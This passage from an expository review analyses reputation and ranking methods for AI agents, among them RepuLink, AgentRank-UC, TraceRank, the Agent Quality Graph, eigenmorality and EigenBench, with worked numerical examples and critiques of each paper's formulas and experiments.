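Wu and Konstantinidis write α for m, but m is not a damping factor, because the score circulates without restarts. Convergence to a single answer therefore depends on the Perron–Frobenius theorem, which requires the combined network to be connected and aperiodic (Wu and Konstantinidis call its matrix *primitive*). As with undamped PageRank, a single agent that nobody has rated well or endorsed breaks this condition. The proof also assumes that no row of T or E is empty, although many members of a real network endorse nobody.

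Newcomers start with (1−m) times the endorsement they receive. If m = 0.5 and an endorser with a score of 0.02 divides its endorsements equally among four agents, a newcomer among them gets 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.0025 from that endorser. Wu and Konstantinidis tested this with three newcomers, each with 50 endorsers drawn mainly from members of high, average or low reputation. The newcomers' starting scores were high, moderate and low respectively, as the formula ensures. They did not check whether the newcomers later deserved these scores.

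### Passing blame and credit back

RepuLink converts the negative points that agent j has received into a signal sⱼ = 1 − e^(−b × points), which rises from 0 towards 1. The penalty for an endorser i is

πᵢ = γ[Eᵢ₁(s₁ + π₁) + Eᵢ₂(s₂ + π₂) + …].

An endorser is penalized for the bad feedback of the agents it endorsed and for the penalties those agents incurred through their own endorsements, both discounted by γ. The series γEs + γ²E²s + γ³E³s + … gives these penalties and converges for γ below one. Positive points produce rewards in the same way.

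Both signals depend on totals, so they saturate for busy agents. If b is 0.05 for both signals, an agent with 1,000 positive and 100 negative points has a reward signal of 1.00 and a penalty signal of 0.99, which nearly cancel. An agent with ten positive points and no negative ones has a reward signal of 0.39. Endorsing the second agent therefore brings a far larger reward, although the first has satisfied many more customers.

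RepuLink also weakens endorsements of agents with bad feedback, then rescales each row to sum to one. If an endorser has vouched for only one agent, the rescaling undoes the change.

### A chain of three endorsements

Suppose A endorses B, B endorses C, and C endorses D. D has received ten negative points, b = 0.02 and γ = 1/2. D's signal is 1 − e^(−0.2) = 0.181, so the penalties are

- C: 0.181/2 = 0.091
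- B: 0.181/4 = 0.045
- A: 0.181/8 = 0.023.

If C had also endorsed nine agents with clean records just as strongly, all three penalties would be a tenth as large. Endorsing many agents therefore reduces the penalties for a bad endorsement.

The effect on the scores depends on when RepuLink subtracts the penalties. In this example, all four agents start at 0.25, with m = 0.5 and no rewards. A, B and C each split their good ratings equally between the other two, and D splits its good ratings equally among A, B and C. One update gives these scores, scaled to sum to one.

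| Penalties | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.190 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.143 |
| Subtracted before the forward step | 0.185 | 0.352 | 0.352 | 0.111 |
| Subtracted after the forward step | 0.201 | 0.344 | 0.281 | 0.174 |

The published algorithm subtracts penalties before the forward step. That step then replaces C's own score with what others pass to C, so C's penalty lowers the score of D, the agent C endorses, and C's score rises. Repeating the update with the same feedback leaves C at about 0.34, compared with 0.33 without penalties. Subtracting penalties after the forward step punishes C as intended, but rescaling then raises D's score because D isn't penalized for its own bad feedback. The formulas in the paper's ablation study, which removes parts of the method to see their effect, appear to subtract penalties last.

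Another problem is that the penalties do not shrink as the network grows, while the average score does, because the scores sum to one. On Bitcoin-OTC, with 5,881 members, the average score is 0.00017, so a penalty of 0.091 would be more than 500 times the average.

### The experiments

Wu and Konstantinidis simulated seven agents over 30 time slots. Three of the agents received positive ratings 60% of the time. One of these endorsed a reliable agent, one endorsed an unreliable agent, and one endorsed nobody. The first agent's plotted score rose to about 0.87 and the second's fell to about 0.60. The plot shows square roots of the scores, so the first agent's actual score was about twice the second's. The simulation kept the endorsements fixed because the endorsers would otherwise gradually withdraw them and the effect would disappear.

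The main tests compared EigenTrust with its successors on ratings from Bitcoin-OTC and Bitcoin-Alpha. These sites have no endorsements, so Wu and Konstantinidis used a trust network from Epinions, with 75,879 users and 508,837 links, and matched its users to the Bitcoin traders by identity. Epinions reviewers and Bitcoin traders are separate communities, so these endorsements are probably weak evidence about the traders.

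The baselines were PageRank, EigenTrust, PowerTrust, AbsoluteTrust and ShapleyTrust, which divides credit among peers by a formula from game theory. The four measures were

- AUC, the chance of ranking a high-reputation member above a low-reputation one
- precision, the share of top-ranked members with a high-reputation label
- Kendall's tau, the agreement between two rankings on the order of pairs
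- Spearman's correlation, the agreement between two rankings on members' positions.

Each cell gives the best baseline, then RepuLink.

| Data | AUC | Precision | Kendall | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTC, ratings only | 0.75, 0.83 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.35, 0.46 | 0.43, 0.56 |
| OTC, both layers | 0.73, 0.81 | 0.71, 0.73 | 0.33, 0.44 | 0.41, 0.53 |
| Alpha, ratings only | 0.74, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.77 | 0.33, 0.47 | 0.41, 0.58 |
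| Alpha, both layers | 0.77, 0.85 | 0.72, 0.76 | 0.38, 0.49 | 0.46, 0.60 |

RepuLink won every comparison, but passing blame back cannot explain its lead on ratings alone, where there are no endorsers to blame. Adding the second layer left the lead about the same. The labels for the two-layer test also include each member's number of endorsements, which RepuLink receives as input. (The baselines got the same counts, mixed into their scores afterwards.)

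RepuLink performed best when endorsements had the least weight. On Bitcoin-OTC, its AUC rose from 0.741 with 10% of the weight on ratings to 0.814 with 90%. Wu and Konstantinidis interpret this as evidence that the method is robust, but the same pattern would be expected if the borrowed endorsements were mostly noise.

The ablation study switched the penalties and rewards on and off. Rewards reordered the whole ranking, whereas penalties left most members in place and moved a few up sharply. The study reports only how far members moved, not whether the new order was more accurate, so it does not support the paper's conclusion that backward propagation is crucial for accuracy.

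### What the proofs cover

RepuLink reached a tolerance of 10⁻⁶ in 45 rounds on both datasets. Wu and Konstantinidis prove that the forward update converges within a single time slot, while T and E stay fixed. For the complete update, with fixed penalties and rewards, they prove only that at least one fixed point exists, and state that this does not guarantee that the fixed point is unique or that the update converges.

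Ratings, endorsements, penalties and rewards all change across time slots. Wu and Konstantinidis say that convergence then requires further assumptions, such as that all of these eventually stabilize. A live marketplace may never meet that condition. The demonstration platform in *RepuLink* (2026) recomputes every score after each new rating or endorsement, so its matrices can change with every event.

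## Ranking agents by calls and payments

The methods so far start from a finished graph. To rank real AI agents, someone has to decide which events count as arrows in the graph and then get a record of those events.

| Event | Who can see it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Call | The caller and the agent it called | Whether the work was any good, unless the caller reports it |
| Delegated task with a signed record | Anyone who receives the record | Whether the signer told the truth |
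| Payment on a public blockchain | Everyone | What the buyer got for the money |
| Published review | Everyone | Whether the reviewer ever used the agent |
| Message or comment on a platform | The platform, and often the public | Whether the receiver did anything useful |

These gaps are hard to fill from other data. Xiong and colleagues tried to match ERC-8004 reviews with purchases, but some payments had gone through a shared escrow account that did not show which agent earned them. They could only check whether a reviewer had ever made an x402 payment to anyone. Ramji and colleagues add that several agents may pay from one wallet, which merges their histories.

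Comments are easy to collect, but they mostly record attention. Moltbook is a discussion site where only AI agents can post. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, drew an arrow from each commenter to the agent it answered, and found a few prominent hubs and little two-way exchange. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, tested whether popularity on the site correlates with quality. A language model graded about three comments by each of 5,000 very active agents. An agent's average grade had a correlation of 0.03 with its upvotes and 0.02 with its karma, the site's popularity score. Three comments per agent is a small sample, but correlations this close to zero suggest that a ranking based on attention would be of little use to a delegator.

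### AgentRank-UC: calls, as the callers report them

Krishanamachari and Rajesh propose AgentRank-UC (usage and competence), which uses the caller summaries described earlier. Callers sign their summaries and submit them once per period, an hour or a day. The totals are already decayed so that a call counts half as much after one half-life, which the paper suggests setting between one and seven days. The marketplace audits 1–5% of caller–agent pairs. The called agent may confirm how many calls it received, but only the caller reports whether they went well.

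From these records the marketplace builds two matrices. The usage matrix P holds the share of each caller's decayed calls that went to each agent. The competence matrix Q starts from a smoothed success rate. If N is the decayed number of calls and S the decayed number of successes, the rate is

p̂ = (S + s₀)/(N + s₀ + f₀),

where s₀ and f₀ are imaginary successes and failures that stop a single call from producing a rate of 0 or 1. The next step combines this rate with the other things the caller reported:

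u = θ₁ ln(p̂/(1−p̂)) − θ₂ ln(1 + delay) − θ₃ ln(1 + cost) − θ₄ × risk + θ₅ × quality.

The coefficients θ₁ to θ₅ set how much each part counts. The arrow then gets the competence weight

C = N × ln(1 + eᵘ),

added up over task types, and scaling each caller's weights to sum to one gives Q. The logarithm keeps the weight positive however poor the work was.

PageRank runs once on each matrix, which gives agent j a usage score xⱼ and a competence score yⱼ. Each run has its own damping factor, α for usage and β for competence, and its own restart distribution, which may be even or may favour agents with outside certification. The final score of agent j is proportional to

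xⱼᵖ yⱼ^(1−p),

where p, between 0 and 1, sets the balance. At p = 1/2 this is the geometric mean, which falls when the two scores differ. An agent with 0.04 for usage and 0.01 for competence gets 0.02, while an ordinary average would give 0.025. The marketplace publishes a separate ranking for each task type.

### How much of competence is volume

Suppose that only success counts, so θ₁ = 1 and the other coefficients are zero. Then ln(1 + eᵘ) simplifies to −ln(1 − p̂), the negative logarithm of the estimated failure rate. With one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, an arrow with N calls and F failures has the weight

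C = N × ln((N + 2)/(F + 1)).

An agent that succeeded in all 100 of its calls gets 100 × ln 102, or about 462, while one that failed 500 of 1,000 calls gets 1,000 × ln 2, or about 693. A caller that used only these two agents would give the unreliable one 60% of its competence vote.

Scaling the rows causes a larger error. Take the three agents from the first worked example, with α = β = 1/2 and even restarts. A calls only B, which does the work well. B makes ten calls to A, which fails five, and ten to C, which fails none. C calls only A, which fails every time. EigenTrust would give A no endorsement, because A's tally is zero with B and negative with C.

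| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | 0.385 | 0.359 | 0.256 |
| Competence | 0.355 | 0.344 | 0.301 |
| Blend, p = 1/2 | 0.370 | 0.352 | 0.278 |
| EigenTrust, same restart | 0.235 | 0.353 | 0.412 |

A ranks first for competence even though it failed at least half of the calls from each of its customers. C has called no other agent, so any positive weight on its arrow to A, however small, becomes 100% after scaling.

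Krishanamachari and Rajesh prove that better outcomes on an agent's calls never lower its score, but an extra failed call can still raise the score. If an agent has failed 50 of a caller's 100 calls, one more failure raises its usage weight by 1% and lowers its competence weight by 0.4%. At p = 1/2, the net effect is a slightly higher score, at least if the caller makes so many other calls that the row totals barely change. An agent with only ten failures in 100 calls would lose 2.5% of its competence weight, and its score would fall.

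### The simulations

Krishanamachari and Rajesh tested AgentRank-UC on 100 simulated agents and three task types, because no marketplace collects the reports AgentRank-UC needs. Each agent had a true success probability for each task. Some were popular but mediocre, some excellent in one niche, some strong at everything, and some cheap but risky. A newcomer arrived partway through, and a clique of colluding agents called one another. The main run had 40 periods of 200 calls each.

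Krishanamachari and Rajesh compared four rankings: AgentRank-UC, usage alone, competence alone, and a plain success rate that pools all callers' reports. The plain success rate did best on the true competence of its ten top-ranked agents. AgentRank-UC clearly beat usage alone and came close to competence alone. They call the plain success rate an oracle because in their simulation an agent performs equally well for every caller.

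The only numerical results come from a test with a clique of five to ten agents. Each cell lists the results for the three task types in order.

| Method | Clique's share of the total score | True competence of the top ten outside the clique |
|---|---|---|
| Usage alone | 0.14, 0.16, 0.17 | 0.83, 0.77, 0.79 |
| AgentRank-UC | 0.11, 0.12, 0.12 | 0.85, 0.81, 0.83 |
| Competence alone | 0.08, 0.09, 0.08 | 0.86, 0.84, 0.82 |
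| Plain success rate | 0.07, 0.07, 0.06 | 0.88, 0.88, 0.87 |

The paper's introduction states that the blend outperforms both usage alone and competence alone, but the table supports this only for usage. Competence alone gave the clique a smaller share of the score than the blend did on every task, and found better agents on two of the three. In another experiment, Krishanamachari and Rajesh fixed the call records and raised p from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125. The quality of the ranking moved smoothly from the competence result to the usage result and never exceeded the better of the two.

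The plain success rate probably did better because it pools calls from all callers. With 8,000 calls spread over nearly 30,000 combinations of caller, agent and task, many arrows must carry only one call. AgentRank-UC smooths each arrow separately, so an arrow with one success gets a weight of ln 3 = 1.10 and an arrow with one failure gets ln 1.5 = 0.41. If every arrow carried one call, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time would get only 37% more competence weight per call than one that succeeds half of the time. The plain rate uses about 27 calls per agent and task, enough to tell these two agents apart.

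The simulated clique also reported its outcomes honestly. Its members called one another often, but the simulation drew each success or failure from the agent's true ability. The paper lists invented successes as a threat but does not test them. They would distort the plain success rate most, because it gives every caller's reports equal weight.

Other evidence suggests that pooling is enough when raters are honest. Chard and colleagues built Cairn, a service where agents look up a tool or another agent before using it and rate it afterwards. Its score is an average of the ratings plus two made-up ones, with older ratings counting less. In simulations with honest raters, the scores of unreliable agents came within 0.017 of their true accuracy on average, without any propagation. But when nearly half of the population gave every peer a zero, Cairn classified almost all the honest agents as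 unreliable. The case for propagation therefore depends on whether it helps in networks like that one, where marketplace operators cannot assume that most raters are honest.

Two further experiments tested how AgentRank-UC responds to change. In the first, one popular agent's success probability dropped by 0.2 in period 18 and a specialist's rose by 0.07. The ranking adjusted quickly with a half-life of 4 periods, and more smoothly but later with a half-life of 16. In the second experiment, a capable newcomer with no history climbed the ranking gradually under an even restart, and sooner under a restart that slightly favoured newcomers.

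### When the ranking steers the calls

After each period, callers choose an agent with a probability proportional to

(1 − ρ − γ) × popularity + ρ × the caller's own estimate of competence + γ × published score + ε,

where ε keeps a little exploration going. As noted earlier, the convergence proof assumes fixed matrices and does not cover this feedback loop.

In their simulations, Krishanamachari and Rajesh replaced the proportional rule with a softmax, in which the probability of calling an agent grows exponentially with the caller's preference for it. They chose it to avoid locking callers into one agent. But Akian and colleagues found that a similar rule has several self-consistent rankings when the preference is strong, so whether the softmax avoids lock-in depends on its settings, which the paper does not give. The loop was probably weak in these runs. Published scores average 0.01 across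 the 100 agents, while competence estimates range from roughly 0.5 to 0.9, so a caller's own estimate would have counted for far more unless the program rescaled the scores.

Chard and colleagues measured how routing affects the evidence. In their simulation, some agents always gave wrong answers, and Cairn had to identify them from ratings. They scored Cairn by F1, which is 1 if a detector flags all of these agents and no others.

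| How callers choose | F1 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.00 |
| In proportion to score | 0.94 |
| Only agents above a cut-off for score and confidence | 0.07 |

The cut-off stops the calls that would have produced more evidence. Callers may still have received good answers despite the F1 of 0.07, because a filter that drops a liar after one or two bad ratings protects its users but leaves few ratings on the public record. Taken literally, the filter also excludes every new agent, because unrated agents start with a confidence of zero. AgentRank-UC avoids this with an exploration term, and EigenTrust does so by reserving 10% of downloads for unknown peers.

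### TraceRank: payments as endorsements

A marketplace can use payments, which are already public, instead of relying on callers' reports. *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies* (Shi and Joo, 2025) presents TraceRank, a method designed for x402 that counts each payment as an endorsement of the service that receives it. The strength of the endorsement depends on who paid.

Ranking services by number of payments or total revenue can put spam first. In one example, a spam service promises a million tokens to anyone who sends a dollar, and 10,000 new wallets pay it. A background-check service earns $5,000 from 50 expert customers, so the spam service leads on both measures. PageRank without outside information, by contrast, favours currency issuers and exchanges on payment graphs, because payments have to pass through them whether or not the payer likes them.

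TraceRank starts by giving each address a seed score s from outside data, such as its trading record or its standing on a social network. An address without such data gets zero. The arrow from payer j to service i has the weight

Fⱼᵢ = sum over payments of ln(1 + dollars) × e^(−λ × age in days).

TraceRank divides each weight by the total arriving at the service, which gives shares wⱼᵢ, and repeats

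rᵢ = sᵢ + α(w₁ᵢr₁ + w₂ᵢr₂ + …).

This is the incoming scaling described earlier, which converges in the maximum norm and makes the bracket the average score of the payers. Wallets with a score of zero cannot raise a service's score, however many of them pay, so the spam service gets nothing. Having millions of payers does not raise an exchange's score either, because an average does not grow with the number of payers.

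The average also falls when low-scoring customers arrive. Suppose a service has received one payment of $100 from a payer with score 1. Its average is 1. Then ten wallets with a score of zero pay $1 each. The weights are ln 101 = 4.615 for the reputable payer and 10 × ln 2 = 6.931 for the others, so the average drops to

4.615/(4.615 + 6.931) = 0.40.

| Payments received | Average score of payers |
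|---|---|
| One of $100 from a payer with score 1 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus ten of $1 from zero-score wallets | 0.40 |
| A hundred of $1 from the reputable payer, plus the same ten | 0.91 |
| Fifty of $100 from payers with score 1, plus 10,000 of $1 from zero-score wallets | 0.03 |

The last row shows Shi and Joo's background-check service after it becomes popular with the public. It still has all its expert customers but has lost 97% of the score they gave it.

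A competitor could do this on purpose. Halving the score in the first row would take 27 payments of 19 cents, which would cost about $5.60 including the average network fee of 1.7 cents that Ramji and colleagues use. Leaving zero-score payers out of the average would stop this attack, but wallets with a very small positive score would lower the average almost as much.

The third row shows another flaw: Shi and Joo use the logarithm to limit the influence of big spenders, but they apply it to each payment before adding the payments up. One payment of $100 has a weight of 4.6, while a hundred payments of $1 have a total weight of 69.3. A buyer can therefore gain influence by splitting a payment into smaller ones, and agents that pay per request do so anyway. Taking the logarithm of each buyer's total, as one of Ramji and colleagues' weightings does, would remove the effect.

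The age factor matters only when a service gains new payers alongside its old ones. If customers stop paying, all the service's weights shrink by the same factor and their shares stay the same. An abandoned service therefore keeps its average until its last payment falls outside the period the operator chose to include.

Much of the ranking also comes from the seeds. A buyer that sells nothing receives no payments, so its score is its seed. A service with only such customers gets α times their average seed, plus its own seed. Scores pass beyond direct customers only where services buy from each other. TraceRank's ability to find good services therefore depends on, for example, whether successful traders are good judges of a background check. Shi and Joo do not test this.

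A service's search score is its TraceRank multiplied by its similarity to the query. A service with no seed and no scored customers gets zero, however well it matches the query. The TraceRank paper reports no ranking experiment and leaves the comparison with simpler methods to future work.

### Fetch.ai's AgentRank

A marketplace operator can see messages between its own agents without asking anyone to report them. Fetch.ai, which runs the AI agent marketplace Agentverse, announced AgentRank in *Introducing AgentRank* (2025). This system is unrelated to AgentRank-UC. In its message graph, each arrow runs from sender to receiver and gains weight with every message. The system ignores messages between agents with the same owner, drops agents left with no arrows, and computes a PageRank-like score each day from the last 30 days of messages. Search combines this score with other signals, such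 as how well an agent matches the query.

The announcement does not give the damping factor or the restart. It does disclose a gap in the ownership filter, since Fetch.ai does not know who owns agents that run outside Agentverse without registering. An owner could run such agents at home and have them message a registered one. Even when two agents have different owners, a message between them shows only that one contacted the other.

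It is also unclear how much AgentRank still affects rankings. Agentverse's *Agents Ranking*, an earlier version of the site's documentation, lists nine factors, including a verified domain, the quality of the agent's description, its interactions and its profile picture. The later *Ranking* page adds successful evaluations. Neither page mentions AgentRank or an agent's position in the message graph. The interaction counts they mention treat all senders alike, so an agent's total would rise by the same amount whether a leading agent or a new account contacted it.

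### The Agent Quality Graph

Ranking agents from different marketplaces together would require a common record format. Hori (2026) proposes one in *Agent Quality Graph (AQG)*, an Internet-Draft that expired in early November 2026. Internet-Drafts are working papers for possible internet standards and lapse after six months.

For each delegated task, the delegator would sign a record naming both agents, the task category and the outcome. All the records between two agents add up to one arrow:

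weight = sum over records of outcome × recency,

where a success counts 1, a partial success 0.5, a timeout −0.2 and a failure −0.5, and recency halves every 90 days. An agent with only successes and failures therefore has a positive weight once it succeeds more than a third of the time. Each task category has its own graph and its own scores. The formula is

score of i = (1−d)/N + d × sum over delegators j of [score of j × w(j→i) / out-degree of j],

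with d = 0.85, N the number of agents, and w(j→i) the "normalized" arrow weight.

The draft does not define the normalization, which matters because weights can be negative. Suppose a delegator has one success with B and two failures with C, all recent. The weights are 1 and −1, so their sum is zero and cannot be used as a divisor. If C had one failure and one timeout instead, the sum would be 0.3 and the shares would be 3.33 and −2.33. After division by the out-degree of 2 and multiplication by 0.85, their absolute values still add up to 2.4, so the contraction proof fails. Dividing by the sum of absolute values, as Borgs and colleagues do for trust and distrust, would fix this.

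Dividing by the out-degree also looks like a mistake if the weights already sum to one. An agent with ten contractors would pass on 8.5% of its score in total, compared with 85% for an agent with one. Endorsements from agents that have tried the most contractors would therefore count least.

The draft rescales all scores before publication so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. For the three agents of the first worked example, 0.385, 0.359 and 0.256 would become 1, 0.8 and 0. The published score shows where an agent falls between the worst and the best, so 0.8 does not mean an 80% chance of success. The global score is a weighted average over categories, but the draft does not specify the weights. In its sample reply, an agent scores 0.92 from 156 booking records and 0.78 from 23 scheduling records, with a global score of 0.87. Weighting by number of records would give 0.90,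 and a plain average would give 0.85.

Hori also describes protections against cheating. An agent needs ten records before its score appears, and new agents have no score until established agents delegate to them. But the formula gives every agent (1−d)/N from the start. If hidden scores still enter the calculation, a new account can pass on reputation before its own score is visible.

The draft makes much more information public than AgentRank-UC does. Anyone could request the graph around an agent and learn which agents it works with. The record format includes a field for a task description, with a two-night hotel booking as the example, although Hori writes that the records contain only agent identifiers and no user data. The draft reports no experiment.

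TrustChain, another proposal submitted to the IETF, the internet standards body, builds its arrows from matched pairs of records. It scores agents with personalised random walks or with maximum flow, which is the most trust that can pass between two agents when each arrow has a limited capacity. It then multiplies the score by measures of how intact the agent's record is and how varied its partners are.

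*Deliberative Curation* (2026) uses such scores to set voting power among AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. Each agent's voting power combines its own track record with its EigenTrust score, within a lower and an upper limit. If an agent has no positive interactions, the protocol spreads that agent's trust evenly over all agents, which removes EigenTrust's safeguard of sending it to the pre-trusted peers.

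### Have users benefited?

None of these proposals reports whether people got better results from the agents it ranked. Fetch.ai published a list of its top ten agents but no comparison of search with and without AgentRank.

In the best test on real transactions, Ramji and colleagues predicted which new provider each of 813 x402 buyers would pay next. Their best payment-graph rating put the right provider first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. Payments therefore help predict what agents go on to buy. But agents can keep buying from a poor service, so the test cannot show that the ranking would improve their choices.

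*Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems* (2026) measured the effect of ranking by reputation, though without propagation. It took lists of websites that two other methods had selected for users' requests and reordered them solely by how often each site had ended up in use on related earlier requests. On a standard measure of the order of the top five, the reordered lists were worse by 2.24 points in one case (95% interval 0.79 to 3.74) and by 3.68 in the other (2.25 to 5.17). The score used only related requests, so it was closer to topic-specific reputation than to one overall number, but it still lost information that the original rankings had used.

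## Ranking AI models by their judgements of one another

Calls and payments reveal little about qualities such as kindness, for which the only evidence is somebody's opinion. If the ranked agents judge one another, the calculation can weight each opinion by the score of the agent that gave it, as EigenTrust does with ratings. An agent then scores highly when high-scoring agents judge it favorably.

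### Eigenmorality

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Eigenmorality* (2014), defined a moral person as someone who cooperates with moral people and refuses to cooperate with immoral ones. He resolved the circularity as PageRank does. Everyone starts with equal credits and earns more by cooperating with others, especially those who already have many credits. After many rounds, each person's share of the credits settles.

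Aaronson's scheme passes credit in the opposite direction from PageRank. A web page scores higher when good pages link to it, whereas a person scores higher by being good to good people, whatever those people do in return.

*Morality metrics on iterated prisoner's dilemma players* (Singer-Clark, 2014) tested the idea on simple programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the iterated version, the same two players play repeatedly. Singer-Clark measured how often each program cooperated with each opponent and computed two scores. *Eigenjesus* counts cooperation from 0 to 1, so defecting never earns credit. *Eigenmoses* counts it from −1 to 1, so a player earns credit by defecting against players with negative scores.

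Axelrod's *Calculate Morality Metrics*, a documentation page for a software library that runs such tournaments, gives an example with four players.

| Player | Eigenjesus | Eigenmoses |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| Always defects | 0 | −0.37 |
| Tit-for-tat (copies the opponent's last move) | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Grudger (cooperates until the opponent defects once) | 0.58 | 0.60 |

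Tit-for-tat and the grudger cooperate with everyone except the defector. Under eigenmoses, the unconditional cooperator gets 0.37 from itself and 0.60 from each of these two, but loses 0.37 for cooperating with the defector, for a total of 1.20. Tit-for-tat gets the same amounts from the three cooperative strategies and gains almost 0.37 for punishing the defector, for a total of 1.94. Dividing the two totals by the eigenvalue, 3.23, gives the strategies' scores of 0.37 and 0.60 again.

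In Singer-Clark's larger tournament, the unconditional cooperator ranked first under eigenjesus but below the median under eigenmoses. Tit-for-two-tats, a more forgiving version of tit-for-tat, ranked first under eigenmoses, while tit-for-tat ranked sixth. The constant defector ranked last under both. Neither score depends on who defected first, so an aggressor and a retaliator can score similarly.

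Aaronson raised the most serious objection himself. Suppose 98% of players belong to one group and 2% to another, and players can tell the groups apart by some trivial feature. Players are always kind to their own group and cruel to the other. By both scores, the majority is almost perfectly good and the minority almost perfectly evil.

Yet the two groups behave identically, since each is kind to its own members and cruel to outsiders. Scores of +1 for the majority and −1 for the minority solve the eigenmoses equation, and so do the reverse scores. The starting credits determine which solution is reached. If everyone starts with one credit, the first round gives each majority member a positive total and each minority member a negative one, so the majority ends up with the +1 scores even if it is only 51% of the population.

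A player's score also depends on which opponents it meets. *Reactive means in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) avoids this by rating a strategy on two numbers, its chances of cooperating after the opponent cooperates and after the opponent defects. But these numbers don't reflect whether the opponent deserved cooperation, which eigenmorality was meant to capture. Aaronson concedes that someone must choose among such formulas, and that this choice is already a moral judgement.

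### EigenBench: from answers to a trust matrix

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), inspired by *Eigenmorality*, ranks language models by how well they follow a written set of values, called a constitution. Its constitution for "universal kindness" has eight criteria, such as preferring the answer that "seems motivated by actual caring rather than performative concern". Credit flows from the judge to the model it favours, as in PageRank but unlike in *Eigenmorality*.

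The program picks a scenario, such as a question from the Reddit forum AskReddit, and two models answer it without knowing the criteria. A third model, chosen at random, judges the answers without knowing which models wrote them. It first writes a reflection on each answer, then picks a winner or declares a tie on each criterion.

Judges often favour an answer because of its position, so each judge sees every pair in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie. Claude 3 Haiku chose the second answer in both orders for 40% of pairs without the reflection step and 26% with it.

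The next step fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each contestant a strength and sets its chance of winning to its share of the two strengths. A single strength per model would assume that all judges mean the same thing by kindness. EigenBench instead fits a vector vⱼ for each evaluated model j, its *disposition*, and a vector uᵢ for each judge i, its *lens*. The strength of j in the eyes of i is

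sᵢⱼ = e^(uᵢ·vⱼ),

where uᵢ·vⱼ is the dot product. With a number λᵢ for how readily judge i declares ties, the chance that i prefers j to k is

sᵢⱼ / (sᵢⱼ + sᵢₖ + λᵢ√(sᵢⱼsᵢₖ)).

The trust matrix extends this to all N models at once. The entry Tᵢⱼ is the probability that judge i, shown every model's answer, would pick j's as the best, choosing at random between two that tie. In a formula,

Tᵢⱼ = [sᵢⱼ + ½λᵢ × (sum of √(sᵢⱼsᵢₖ) over k ≠ j)] / (the same expression summed over all j).

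EigenTrust, without a restart, then turns T into one score per model. Chang and colleagues compare the result to a rotating judgeship, in which each judge appoints as its successor the model that it thinks answered best. A model's score is the share of time it would spend as judge. They convert the score tⱼ to the Elo scale used in chess by

1500 + 400 log₁₀(N·tⱼ),

so a model with an average share gets 1500.

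### What the single score hides

Suppose A gives warm answers, B gives frank ones, and C gives answers that are moderately warm and moderately frank. Judge A weighs only warmth, judge B weighs only frankness, and judge C weighs both equally. With the dispositions (ln 4, 0), (0, ln 4) and (ln 2, ln 2), the lenses (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), and no ties, the trust matrix is as follows.

| Judge | Trust in A | Trust in B | Trust in C |
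|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/7 | 1/7 | 2/7 |
| B | 1/7 | 4/7 | 2/7 |
| C | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A and B tie at 0.35 and C scores 0.30, although anyone who cares only about warmth should rank A first and B last. That ranking can be recovered from the fitted vectors but not from the scores.

Real judges disagree in this way too. Chang and colleagues prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku to act as 20 historical figures and had them judge one another's kindness. Their lenses fell along a range from secular figures, such as Richard Feynman and Lenin, to religious ones, such as Pope Francis. In a run with 37 models, the fit kept improving until the vectors had about 30 coordinates. The final score reduces these to a single number.

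### Why there is no restart

Every entry of T is positive because an exponential is always positive. T therefore satisfies Frobenius's test without being multiplied by itself, and the calculation converges to the same answer from any starting point.

The matrix in effect contains its own restart. In the example, every judge gives at least 1/7 of its vote to A, 1/7 to B and 2/7 to C, so all judges split 4/7 of their vote identically. The update is therefore identical to PageRank with a damping factor of 3/7 and a restart that sends a quarter to A, a quarter to B and half to C.

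EigenTrust's restart also ties the scores to peers known to be honest. EigenBench has no such anchor unless the operator adds one. Chang and colleagues tried adding one with six models and two people, sending part of the score in each round to the models that one or the other person preferred. The scores without any human input mostly fell between the two people's.

### Results

The main test used eight language models from 2025, about 30,000 comparisons for each constitution and 1,000 AskReddit scenarios. The models also rated their own kindness from 1 to 7.

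| Model | Kindness | Conservatism | Deep ecology | Own kindness rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1551 | 1505 | 1530 | 7.00 |
| Qwen 3 | 1538 | 1452 | 1526 | 7.00 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1530 | 1520 | 1482 | 6.13 |
| Kimi K2 | 1493 | 1439 | 1603 | 6.88 |
| GPT 4.1 | 1489 | 1505 | 1450 | 6.50 |
| Grok 4 | 1484 | 1529 | 1426 | 7.00 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 1447 | 1516 | 1435 | 6.25 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1435 | 1514 | 1472 | 6.50 |

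EigenBench's rankings differ by constitution, so it does not simply measure which model writes best. Self-ratings were a poor guide to rank. Claude 4 Sonnet rated its own kindness lowest and came third, while Grok 4 gave itself full marks and came sixth.

EigenBench also detected a deliberate change to a model. Llama 3.1 8B ranked last of six small models on a constitution about being loving, with a score of 1426. A version fine-tuned on that constitution scored 1573, and a version given it only as a prompt scored 1579.

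The 37-model run used 140,000 comparisons. Chang and colleagues split the data into samples to see how much chance affects the scores, and their fitted curve implies that two samples of 70,000 comparisons give scores about 0.03 apart in the sum norm. This precision takes many model calls, because each comparison needs up to five: two answers, two reflections and a verdict. In a 2026 conference talk, Chang and colleagues proposed having judges assess answers directly instead of in pairs, so that the work would grow with the square of the number of models instead of the cube.

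### Checks against people and known answers

Seven people, including some of the researchers, each judged the models' kindness on about 50 scenarios. Chang and colleagues fitted a list of trust scores for each person and each model, and measured the distance between two lists by summing the absolute differences between their scores. The average distance was 0.3133 between two people and 0.3130 between a person and a model. The researchers conclude that models approximate human judgements about as well as people approximate each other's.

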